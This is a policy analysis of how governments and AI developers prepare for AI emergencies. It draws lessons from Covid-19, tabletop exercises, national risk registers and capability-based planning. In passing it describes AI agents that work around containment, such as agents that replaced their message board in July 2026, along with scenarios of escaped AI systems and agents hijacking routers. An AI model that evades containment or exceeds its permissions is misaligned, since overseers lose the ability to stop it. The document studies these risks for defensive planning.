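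Banks' capital buffers are harder to copy for AI because capital is unusually flexible. A bank can use the same €8 billion to cover bad mortgages, fraud or a fine. A hospital's paper forms help when its software stops working, but not when an attacker has published its patients' records. An AI supervisor would therefore have to require several kinds of buffer and decide how much of each.

Stress tests can also be designed around the wrong danger. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds. The Federal Reserve's main stress-test scenario the year before had assumed a deep recession with very low rates.

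### Britain's plan for influenza

*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that Britain was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency, although many people in 2019 believed it was among the countries best prepared for a pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy was written in 2011 for influenza and never updated.

The strategy assumed that half the population might fall ill and that 2.5% of those people might die. For 67 million people, that is

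67,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths

Being well prepared meant being able to cope with deaths on this scale. The strategy said very little about preventing them, on the assumption that a new virus would almost certainly be impossible to contain.

Britain's planners had a scenario for diseases other than influenza, but they based it entirely on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03 and expected basic contact tracing to control such an outbreak. Britain therefore had a plan for a huge outbreak that nobody could stop and a scenario for a small one that officials could stop easily. Neither fit Covid-19, which was huge but which governments could slow. The existing contact tracing system could handle only a few hundred cases, so officials had to build a national one during the pandemic.

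Ministers virtually abandoned the 2011 strategy when Covid-19 arrived. They improvised a lockdown. Nobody had worked out beforehand when one would be justified or how it would affect the economy. National output fell by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown. Hallett cites an estimate that government spending on the pandemic will exceed £376 billion. The National (2024) puts the death toll in Britain at about 230,000.

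The UK Covid-19 inquiry found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, told the inquiry that the decision to manage a disaster rather than prevent it was a much bigger error than the focus on influenza. He had an obvious interest in blaming the strategy, and Hallett, the inquiry's chair, points out that he had been responsible for it since July 2018. But his argument is convincing, because the strategy would have offered few ways to slow a severe influenza pandemic either. Similarly, a plan for AI-assisted cyberattacks that covered only compensation for victims would be bad even if the attack happened exactly as predicted.

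Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency-planning secretariat, reasonably argued that nobody could plan for everything and that her staff lacked the capacity to study many pandemic scenarios. Hallett accepts that surprises will happen, but says that another coronavirus outbreak was foreseeable after SARS and MERS. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, suggested building capabilities useful in many emergencies instead of a specific response to each.

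The experience of South Korea and Taiwan suggests that preparing for one crisis can help with a different one. After a MERS outbreak in 2015, South Korea added isolation beds and built a network of public and private laboratories that could quickly increase testing. Taiwan made similar use of its experience with SARS. Both countries were preparing for the last disease, but they could use their laboratories and tracing teams against COVID-19. Taiwan also restricted travel early, so it is hard to tell how much its other preparations helped.

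### An exercise that changed little

The government had already received a warning about its plans from Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for an influenza pandemic in which more than 950 people took part in October 2016. According to Hallett, the exercise showed that Britain's preparations were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Officials also found that departments had planned separately and that hospitals and care homes could not expand their services enough.

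Ministers discussed the exercise in February 2017 and set up a board to fix the problems. Their committee never met again, and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. Hancock said the board's existence had reassured him. The health department suspended a study of quarantine methods in East Asia because it had other priorities.

The exercise had faults. It began in the seventh week of the imaginary pandemic, so nobody practised stopping the virus early. Only 8 of the 42 local resilience forums, which coordinate emergency services in each area, took part. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, did not obtain the report until 2020, after another organisation had gone to court. The association's chief executive told the inquiry that councils would have planned differently if they had known about issues such as quarantine.

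The National reports that Hallett wants the government to test a new pandemic strategy in a national exercise at least every three years. Three years is too long for AI, since a plan can go out of date even between annual reviews.

### How far the comparisons apply to AI

Experience from pandemics could make it look easier to detect AI's role in a crisis than it will be. Doctors can test a patient for a virus, and scientists published the new coronavirus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but there is no comparable test for whether AI caused a power cut.

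WannaCry was also a fixed program, which is why registering one domain name could stop it. AI agents can try something else when a method fails, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they replaced their message board. A defence that works one day might therefore fail the next, so plans for AI attacks need to allow for repeated containment.

In other ways, an AI crisis could be easier to manage than the pandemic was. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. But it cannot recall an open-weight model once others have downloaded it, just as no one can recall a virus. The pandemic is therefore a useful comparison for only some AI crises.

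The biggest difference from 2008 is that central banks and finance ministries already had authority over the banking system, while most AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, only do research and give advice. Chatham House recommends giving the institutes more money and formal roles in a crisis, and setting legal limits on emergency powers. The National Cyber Security Centre's performance in 2017 is encouraging because it shows that a new organisation can coordinate a response if other experts respect it, but that response was brief and used a simple fix.

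Countries had similar reasons to cooperate in 2008 because the financial crisis hit all major economies at once. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments argued over the virus's origin and competed for vaccines. Chatham House expects cooperation to be hardest when people dispute a crisis's origins or can blame a particular country. An attack that used a Chinese open-weight model, or a model that had escaped from an American laboratory, would probably meet both conditions. In that respect, Covid-19 may be a better guide than the financial crisis, although it is the least encouraging of the three cases.

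### European officials and an invented model

Exercises avoid some of these problems because their designers can write scenarios about AI directly. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members whose government had funded and promoted FlowGPT, an imaginary model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks.

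The officials disagreed about when a rise in attacks becomes a national crisis, and they spent time debating this instead of responding. Acting against FlowGPT's developer was also politically difficult, because it meant admitting that the government had supervised it badly and harming a company they considered a strategic asset. They had no reliable way to assess the model themselves, so they depended on what its developer chose to tell them.

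Halfway through, the organisers introduced an equally capable open-weight competitor with few safeguards. The officials could no longer contain the danger by putting pressure on one company. They had to consider how to protect infrastructure directly, and whether to share intelligence only with close allies or also with possible adversaries.

Afterwards they named several priorities:

- escalation thresholds agreed in advance;
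- reviews of how exposed infrastructure and government systems are to AI-assisted attacks;
- government experts who can evaluate models independently;
- practical advice for the organisations most at risk, instead of general warnings;
- international arrangements that can start quickly;
- regular information from developers, which governments could demand as a condition of funding or contracts.

The organisers had built the dependence on the developer into the scenario, so it is unsurprising that the players noticed it. The argument over the threshold is more informative, because experienced officials could not settle it even though they knew the exercise was about a crisis. The lack of a review of exposed systems is also easy to check with each government outside the exercise.

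### Exercises elsewhere

American players have had similar trouble working out whom to blame. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four exercises in which players advised the US president during a global cyberattack by AI agents. They recommended incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or an AI system acting on its own. In July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face needed nine days to trace a much smaller attack, so a real president might have to choose a response before anyone knew who or what was responsible.

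RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes games in which China exploited Americans' anger about AI and job losses, and physical attacks on AI infrastructure followed. Players struggled to tell genuine protest from foreign interference in time to act. They also found that state and local officials might face the attacks first, without clear communication with federal agencies.

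Disagreements about AI can matter as much as missing information. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, asked players how the US should respond to the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Their answers depended on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought was left. Players who believed the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing normal government procedures. A threshold that mentions AGI would therefore be a poor trigger for emergency powers, because ministers could interpret it in very different ways.

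Coordination was also weak in a NATO simulation of simultaneous cyber, physical and information attacks. An observer quoted by FDD (2026), an American think tank, said that ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other". Some participants joined from their home countries, as they would in a real emergency. The teams had difficulty coordinating across time zones, a problem that would not have appeared with everyone in one room.

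Most AI exercises are small and short. The US federal government's first, in June 2024, brought together more than 50 experts for four hours, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, held one during the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and describes the scenario in *AI & CYBER*. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* gives preliminary findings from a one-day Canadian exercise that spring. Girven reports that his RAND team ran 52 two-hour sessions in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. That averages about 13 players a session.

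Exercises for ordinary cyberattacks can be much larger. Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* (2026) describes a two-day exercise in which more than 5,000 participants responded to simulated attacks on railways and shipping. The EU used it to test its updated crisis plan and its cybersecurity reserve for the first time. Organisers could add the failure of an AI model to such an exercise at little extra cost, so that railway staff and AI specialists practise together.

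### What an exercise can show

Tabletop exercises are good at finding missing legal powers and unclear responsibilities. If a minister asks which law lets her disconnect a model and none of the lawyers can name one, she has probably found a real gap, even if the scenario is far-fetched. An exercise that goes well is weaker evidence of preparedness, because the players know that nobody will die, the organisers give them information that might take days to collect in a real crisis, and all the equipment works as scripted.

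Players' opinions also need careful interpretation. Many participants in the exercises that Smith and colleagues describe thought current American capabilities would be insufficient, but they were judging an attack that the organisers had designed to be overwhelming. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* covers 26 games, and each began with AI advancing faster than governments could control it. Such games can help people think about what to do in that situation, but they don't show how likely it is.

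Organisers could learn more from exercises by deciding beforehand what to measure. Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started* quotes a security researcher who says that companies without a clear aim end up "playing infosec Dungeons and Dragons". A government could, for example, time how long it takes to reach the person at a developer who can stop a model. It could then fix whatever caused the delay and repeat the test six months later. RAND's repeated sessions show that certain disagreements recur with different players. To find out whether practice helps, RAND would have to bring the same players back or compare them with others who had not practised.

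Some of the best preparedness tests need no scenario. Services Australia was slow to read OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach, and a test message sent to the same address on a Friday night a year earlier could have revealed the problem.

Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies are also privately discussing how the public and politicians would react to a disaster, according to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*, which relays a report by Axios. OpenAI says it runs preparedness exercises and does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. According to the report, the companies want to influence the laws that might follow a disaster. If Wilkinson and colleagues are right that a crisis offers only a brief chance for reform, legislators who have not drafted laws beforehand may have to start from the companies' proposals.

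## How ready are governments and companies, and how can they choose what to prepare?

By December 2026, governments had promised more preparation for AI emergencies than they had carried out. Britain publishes a good deal about its emergency planning, so it is the easiest country to check.

### Britain

In February 2026, British ministers received a parliamentary question about whether the next National Risk Register, the public list of the country's most serious risks, would include a scenario in which AI systems escape human control. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office that the 2025 register treated AI as a chronic risk. He added that the technology department's separate AI risk register included loss-of-control scenarios.

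The other question was how the government coordinated its preparations for a loss of control over AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) described research at the AI Security Institute and a fund of up to £27 million for making AI systems follow the goals people give them, but he did not name any way of coordinating a response.

The UK Government published its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) in July. A companion document, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), explains that the government divides risks into acute and chronic. Acute risks are sudden events that need an emergency response, such as floods. Chronic risks weaken the economy, security or way of life over years. The government still classes AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and resistance to antibiotics. The Cabinet Office and Government Office for Science's *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers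 chronic risks separately.

Departments have to show how AI could make each risk on the list of acute risks worse, and the 2026 register has a new entry for "digital resilience failure", based partly on the CrowdStrike outage. Treating AI as one possible cause makes sense for many failures, because a hospital needs the same backup whether AI or an ordinary bug has disabled its computers. But none of the additions described in the guide concerns an AI system that escapes control. Inclusion matters because every risk in the classified assessment behind the register has a lead department, which must write a worst-case scenario and make sure plans exist.

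In July, Angela Eagle, then security minister, defended the lead-department model to the UK Parliament's National Resilience Committee, arguing that the people who know a sector best should plan for its emergencies. The committee's chair said witnesses had called the system "planning and preparedness-light". Since Covid-19, the Cabinet Office has shared the lead in emergencies that affect the whole system, which should help with an AI crisis that begins in one department's area and spreads to another's.

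Officials also test whether the country could respond. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) describes a National Capabilities Assessment that covered 23 response capabilities. For the first time, a dedicated team looked for weaknesses in the assessment. The government has not published the results, so outsiders can't tell whether officials considered an AI emergency. They probably considered one only indirectly, because the assessment uses the government's standard worst-case scenarios.

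The Government Office for Science has written scenarios specifically about AI. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026) reports that they are meant to help officials test policies against different futures. The scenarios, which include a "Slow Burn" and a "Take-off", describe what the world might look like in 2030, but they don't specify what a government should be able to do in each.

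In October the UK government moved closer to planning for AI emergencies. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, promised a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. The digital department, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute will develop ways to contain such incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Ministers also plan to amend a cybersecurity bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses.

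Some defensive work is already producing results. Narayan said a monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses in government systems from 50 days to eight. Staff had also used advanced AI to find more than 400 software flaws, which they then repaired.

Britain's knowledge of the most advanced models is less secure. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the US from using these models, and the AI Security Institute had only recently resumed its tests. If another government can cut off the institute's access to a model, the institute may be unable to examine that model in a crisis.

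On 1 December, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. He cited a recent attack, still under investigation, on the Department for Work and Pensions. The committee could settle arguments over who leads, but it would need to do so before the next attack.

### The United States, China and the EU

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) assigned some of the necessary work to federal agencies. It directed the cybersecurity agency, CISA, to revise its instructions for handling cyberattacks to account for AI, and called for the standards for incident-response teams to include AI. The US had already divided up the response to a severe cyberattack in its National Cyber Incident Response Plan, first published in 2016, which put the justice department in charge of investigating and the homeland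 security department in charge of helping victims.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026) reports that Trump then chose Jay Clayton to head a new Super Intelligence Force. Putting one person in charge could make it clear whom to call, but the title alone does not give Clayton the power to stop a model. The US government's clearest use of such a power is still the export-control order against Anthropic in June.

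The US also announced a channel with China for AI incidents on 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. Axios reported that the two governments planned their next exchange by November. Such a channel would be most valuable if one country suspected the other of an attack that an escaped AI system had carried out. It would then need named officials who answer at any hour and an agreed way to share technical evidence.

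In the EU, who leads the response would depend on the type of crisis. The AI Office could investigate a model, and the Commission could restrict it. EU-CyCLONe, a network of national authorities, helps coordinate the response to large cyberattacks. If a crisis affected several sectors, the country holding the presidency of the Council could activate the EU's political crisis arrangements. The hypothetical attack on card payments could involve all of these, as well as the financial authorities.

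*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) found that European governments knew too little about progress in advanced AI and had fragmented policies. It recommended that the president of the European Commission order a report on preparedness. Such a report might well lead to a better plan, but it would be an early step.

### Companies

Leading developers' safety policies are usually if-then commitments, which require safeguards once a model crosses a threshold for dangerous capabilities, so nobody has to predict when that will happen. But according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, these thresholds differ substantially between developers, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. Under Anthropic's current policy, any slowdown also depends on what its rivals verifiably do.

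Companies have the most direct means of stopping their own models, and since the July attack OpenAI has written rules about who may use them. But companies' plans contain very little guidance for a hospital on what to do once a model has stopped. Executives' private talks about the political aftermath of a disaster don't provide that guidance either.

| | Already available | Promised, voluntary or only proposed |
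| --- | --- | --- |
| UK | Lead departments; model testing by the AI Security Institute; monitoring of weaknesses in government systems | A specialist capability for incidents involving AI agents; reporting rules for serious AI incidents |
| US | Export controls; experience of coordinating responses to cyberattacks | Controls and audits under the White House accord; the work of the Super Intelligence Force |
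| EU | Power to restrict or withdraw general-purpose models; networks for cyber and political crises | A report on preparedness for very advanced AI |
| Developers | Control of models on their own servers; internal monitoring | Any slowdown that depends on rivals |

### What a risk register leaves out

Britain's risk register places each risk on a grid of likelihood and impact. Officials estimate the chance that an event will happen within two years for attacks and other malicious risks, and within five years for accidents and natural hazards. They score the harm from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). A pandemic caused by an unknown "disease X" scores 5 for impact, with a likelihood of 5% to 25%.

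*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. If the experts are right, many AI risks are at least as likely as the pandemic in the register.

The comparison is rough because the experts were not judging harm to Britain alone, and malicious risks are assessed over only two years in the register. If the danger is constant, a 10% chance over five years is about a 4% chance over two, which would put the risk one band lower. The experts' answers also look strange when combined. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 85%. The experts may believe that, but the categories probably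 overlap, so one disaster would count under several headings.

Ranking risks by expected loss works fairly well when people roughly agree on the odds. Suppose a flood has a 10% chance of causing £2 billion of damage, an expected loss of £200 million. An AI-assisted attack would cause £50 billion of damage, but one expert puts its chance at 0.01% and another at 10%. The expected loss is £5 million on the first estimate and £5 billion on the second. The attack could rank far below the flood or far above it, and averaging the estimates would hide the disagreement.

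The worst-case scenarios exclude "highly unlikely extremes". This keeps plans affordable but may leave out the events that ordinary procedures are least able to handle. Planning around one scenario per risk is also dangerous, as Britain's influenza plan showed. The Cabinet Office is reviewing its method so that officials can consider several scenarios for each risk, and expects to make changes from 2027.

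A minister could not decide what to buy from a ranking of risks alone, even an accurate one. For example, a minister could know that a cyberattack is more likely than a power cut without knowing whether anyone has the legal power to disconnect a server. The government partly avoids this problem by preparing for consequences that many emergencies share, such as the loss of essential services. It keeps stockpiles and response teams that are useful whatever the cause. The difficulty is deciding which other capabilities to prepare in the same way.

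### Choosing without a forecast

Robust decision making is a method for planning under deep uncertainty. Analysts test each option in many possible futures, rather than starting from the most likely one. They look for the conditions in which the option fails, then improve it or choose another. Defence planners, financial supervisors and Dutch flood engineers use related methods.

Suppose a government can afford only one of three measures. The table shows how much damage, in millions of pounds, each measure would prevent in three invented crises.

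| Measure | AI-assisted cyberattack | Escaped AI system | Faulty update to a shared model | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better detection of attacks | 500 | 100 | 0 | 500 |
| A team that tracks escaped AI systems | 0 | 600 | 0 | 500 |
| Paper procedures and offline payments | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

A measure's regret is how much less damage it prevents than the best measure for the crisis that happens. A government that chose better detection and then faced an escaped AI system would prevent £100 million of damage instead of £600 million, so its regret would be £500 million. Paper procedures are the best choice in only one of the three crises, but their largest regret is smaller than that of any other measure.

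Forecasts are still useful. In the example, a government that wanted the highest expected benefit should choose one of the specialised measures only if it were more than 50% sure which crisis was coming. It only needs to know whether it is that confident, which is much easier than estimating three exact probabilities. Real choices are harder because the amounts in the table are also uncertain, and adding a fourth crisis can change the result.

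### From scenarios to capabilities

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, published in August 2026 by Isaak Mengesha and four colleagues, applies this approach to AI. Like the Scenario Response Registry, which Mengesha had proposed earlier, the method starts with scenarios, but it uses them to work out what a government must be able to do.

Mengesha and colleagues chose four classes of threat and gave each class three yes-or-no questions.

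| Threat class | Questions that distinguish the scenarios |
| --- | --- |
| Loss of control | Do only a few actors have the AI capability? Is the harm tangible? Has AI begun to improve itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? Does that person have the authority to use AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biology | Does someone intend the outcome? Does that person have the authority? Do only a few actors have the capability? |
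| AI and cyberattacks | Does someone intend the outcome? Do only a few actors have the capability? Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three questions give eight combinations of answers for each class, or 32 in all. The researchers looked for a scenario to fit each combination and preferred the more severe one if several fitted. The paper gives both 28 and 29 as the number of scenarios collected. The attack on card payments is intended, widely available and autonomous. If the first two answers change, the scenario is more like the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody ordered and which began inside one company.

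The questions stop planners from collecting only the scenarios they already worry about. Of the 15 scenarios behind the US government's list of target capabilities, 12 involved terrorism, so the list favoured capabilities useful against terrorism. The AI method has gaps too. None of its four classes centres on a widely used model that stops working, although the cyber class includes unintended events. A planner concerned with correlated failure would want to add a fifth class.

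Next, the researchers describe each capability as an action and a target, such as "contain" and "deployment", which means cutting off an AI system that is in use. They listed 65 capabilities. For every scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions, which the study calls gates:

- Does the scenario create a need for the capability?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?

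The rater then scores the capability's effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3. Each scenario also has a severity score of 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe or 3 for a threat to humanity's existence. Raters write down their reasons before giving any scores.

### One capability in four crises

To assess the power to cut off an AI system in the payment attack, a rater would look for the earliest moment when the power is needed, a well-meaning government knows that it should act, and the action can reach its target. At nine in the morning the second condition fails, because the government can't tell from a few declined cards that an AI attack is under way. If all the conditions are first met at three in the afternoon, when the developer has found the stolen accounts, the rater would score the power as if the government used it then.

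Closing the accounts would stop some of the agents but not those running on open-weight models, so it scores 2 for effectiveness. It would hardly affect honest customers, so it scores 1 for side effects. The response would not fail without it, because payment companies could still disconnect the agents' machines. A government with no contacts at the developer probably could not improvise the closures.

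The next table adds invented ratings for three other crises. All four create a need for the power.

| Crisis | Would the response fail without it? | Effectiveness | Side effects | Severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents on stolen accounts attack card payments | No | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| An escaped AI system spreads through rented servers | Yes | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Criminals attack hospitals with their own copy of an open-weight model | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |
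| A developer's agents hijack internet routers, and stopping them disables a model that hospitals use | Yes | 3 | 3 | 2 |

A government can now apply different decision rules to the same ratings.

| Decision rule | What counts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No-regret | Effectiveness of at least 2, side effects of at most 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Decisive-only | Effectiveness of 3, side effects of at most 2 | 1 of 4 |
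| Do-no-harm | Effectiveness of at least 2, side effects of 1 | 1 of 4 |
| Load-bearing | The response fails without it, effectiveness of at least 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Worst-case | As for load-bearing, but only in crises with a severity of 3 | 1 of 4 |

A cautious minister might reject the power under the do-no-harm rule, while one who feared the worst case might insist on it. They could still agree on the ratings, which makes it easier to see that they disagree about acceptable side effects rather than the facts.

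If hospitals in the last crisis had fallbacks that let them work without the model, the side effects of cutting it off might fall from 3 to 2, and the power would pass the no-regret rule in three crises instead of two. Raters could miss this dependence on fallbacks, because Mengesha and colleagues tell them to assume that later parts of the response are in place. In a country whose hospitals have no fallback, raters would then underestimate the harm of cutting off a model.

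### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on 13 of their 65 capabilities and judged that governments would have to prepare all but one in advance. Existing institutions seemed better suited to biological threats and cyberattacks than to loss of control and concentration of power. A capability was needed but could not be improvised in 62% of cases for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks.

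Bringing institutions together and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules. If that result holds up, governments can start on coordination before they agree on how much risk to accept. But under the decisive-only rule, cutting off a deployed AI system passed in 32% of scenarios, the highest share of any capability, while bringing institutions together passed in only 4%. That low share is plausible because meetings help in almost every crisis but are rarely enough to end one.

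Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. Mengesha and colleagues infer that a government with only some of these is no better off than one with none. If each of the 12 worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would work together only 28% of the time. Making one of them perfect would raise that to 31%, but improving every one to 95% would raise it to 54%. If the pilot's findings about these scenarios are correct, a government should rehearse the whole response and fix its weakest parts rather than spend everything on one excellent team.

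The results are illustrative, as the researchers acknowledge. The team rated the capabilities itself because it had no large panel of experts, and no capability had more than two ratings. Governments have never put most of these capabilities into practice, so the effectiveness scores are informed guesses. The team also doesn't claim that its scenarios are representative. A full version would involve several questions for each of about 1,800 combinations of capability and scenario. The team tried using language models as raters, but says that researchers would have to check them against human experts before relying on them.

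More ratings would not fix every problem. The method counts each scenario equally, so adding five more cyberattacks makes defences against cyberattacks look more valuable. Weighting the scenarios differently would require the forecasts that the method is meant to avoid. A government would also still need budgets and escalation thresholds, because the method doesn't determine how much to spend on each capability or when to use it.

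Two of the study's recommendations are cheap, and sensible even if its numbers are wrong. Governments should choose a lead institution for each class of crisis and check which developers, suppliers and foreign regulators they could reach in an emergency. In Britain, the National Capabilities Assessment would be a natural place to start, but Mengesha and colleagues note that no department is responsible for working out which AI capabilities the whole government needs.

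They also compared their scenarios with the British government's five AI futures. Each scenario could happen in at least two of those futures, so officials can't easily dismiss the whole set as outside their expectations. However, most of the scenarios fit a world of rapid progress and would be much less likely in the Slow Burn future. A government that expects slow progress would therefore have reason to start with capabilities that also help in other emergencies.

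### Two other ways to choose

*AI Preparedness*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, also tests policies against five possible futures: AI progress levels off, a few firms dominate, the US and China race, governments cooperate, or AI automates its own development. Evaluators judged more than 40 policies on urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and performance in each future. The think tank kept 20 that did well across all five, giving extra weight to those that evaluators were most confident about or put in their top ten.

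Few of the 20 policies would help much on the day of a crisis, though AI-assisted cyber defence for critical infrastructure and hiring AI experts into government would. Others, such as a unified European capital market, are mainly meant to make Europe richer and less dependent on foreign companies. These may be good policies, but carrying out most of them could still leave EU officials not knowing who should lead when card payments fail.

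CFG also warns against choosing individual policies from the list, because some depend on others. This weakens CFG's claim that the policies are robust. If a policy works only when governments adopt several others, its performance in five futures matters less than the chance that Europe's governments will adopt the whole package.

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) sorts indicators of a country's current readiness into three groups. Vulnerability covers conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers the immediate response, such as emergency services and medical stockpiles. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term changes, such as training more cybersecurity staff. A developer could use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release in a particular country.

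Researchers who tested a preparedness framework on Australia found possible weaknesses in medical stockpiles, the screening of orders for dangerous chemical and biological materials, and government cybersecurity. They could not say whether Australia was prepared enough, because they had no agreed standard and no comparable results for other countries. The framework covers cyber, chemical and biological risks but leaves out loss of control, because the researchers thought definitions were not yet good enough to measure a country's ability to handle it.

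The framework fits well with capability-based planning, which identifies what a government would need but doesn't measure what it already has. A health ministry could use scenarios to find that it needs specialists who can restore hospital systems, and indicators to estimate how many are available. The indicators will sometimes be crude. For example, Gandhi and colleagues suggest estimating the supply of cybersecurity professionals from how many people in a country use GitHub, a website for sharing code. That figure is easy to collect, but it includes many people who have never worked in security.

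## Does preparedness strengthen prevention or weaken it?

Critics fear that crisis preparedness will take money from prevention, make ministers and developers careless, and give officials powers they later misuse.

### Expected loss

The expected loss from a crisis is its probability multiplied by its damage. With a 10% chance of a loss of 100, in any unit, it is

0.1 × 100 = 10

Prevention mainly lowers the probability of a crisis, and preparedness mainly lowers the damage. If the expected loss starts at 10, halving either the probability or the damage reduces it to 5, and halving both reduces it to 2.5. Whichever measure comes second therefore cuts the expected loss by only 2.5, compared with 5 for the first. This means a country that already tests models well gains less from crisis plans than one that tests them poorly.

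The better investment depends on cost. Each total in the table is government spending plus the remaining expected loss, so the lowest total is best.

| Cost of prevention | Cost of preparedness | Prevention only | Preparedness only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 6.5 |

Doing both prevention and preparedness is best only in the first row. But in practice, governments choose among dozens of measures of each kind, and the cheapest of each are usually worth having.

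Preparedness can reduce only the damage that people can contain or repair. If such damage is a fifth of the total, halving it lowers the expected loss from 10 to 9. If people can't contain or repair any of the damage, as with human extinction, preparedness doesn't reduce the expected loss, while halving the probability of the crisis still lowers it from 10 to 5.

A fast response can sometimes prevent irreversible harm. Suppose an AI system has a 2% chance of escaping its developer's control, and half of such escapes would end in an irreversible disaster. The chance of disaster is then 1%. A team that could find and switch off the system within hours might halve the share of escapes that end in disaster. This would lower the chance of disaster to 0.5%, as would halving the chance of escape.

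The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* uses a finer division, treating risk as a function of threat (who might act, and why), vulnerability (where systems can fail) and consequence. Some measures affect more than one of these. A hospital that divides its network into segments is harder to attack and also loses less when an attack succeeds, so it makes little sense to ask whether the hospital spent the money on prevention or preparedness.

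### Moral hazard

People tend to take more risks when somebody else will bear part of the losses, which economists call moral hazard. Deposit insurance is a well-studied example. It discourages bank runs, but it also gives depositors less reason to care how their bank lends. Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache compared 61 countries between 1980 and 1997 and found that explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking crises more likely, especially where institutions were weak. A developer might test its models less if it expects the state to contain any failure, and a minister might put off a difficult law for the same reason.

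How much it matters if preparedness weakens prevention depends on how well the preparations work. If they halve the damage, they reduce the expected loss unless the probability of a crisis at least doubles. If they reduce the damage by only a tenth, a rise in the probability from 10% to just over 11% cancels the benefit.

| Preparations | Damage | Expected loss if carelessness raises the probability to 15% |
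| --- | --- | --- |
| None (probability stays at 10%) | 100 | 10 |
| Good | 50 | 7.5 |
| Weak but reassuring | 90 | 13.5 |

A preparedness plan is most dangerous when it reassures people more than it protects them. Something like this happened in Britain before Covid-19, when the country's pandemic board reassured Health Secretary Matt Hancock even though it was inactive.

Preparedness can weaken a developer's incentive to prevent a crisis even if the law makes the developer pay for harm. Suppose the expected damage from a crisis is 10, the developer is liable for half of any damage, and a safeguard that costs 2 would halve the probability of a crisis. Without preparedness, the safeguard cuts the developer's expected liability by 2.5, so it is worth buying. If preparedness halves the damage, the safeguard cuts that liability by only 1.25, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it,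 although it would still reduce the expected damage to society by 2.5, which is more than it costs. A government that invests in preparedness may therefore need stricter safety rules or heavier liability to keep developers careful.

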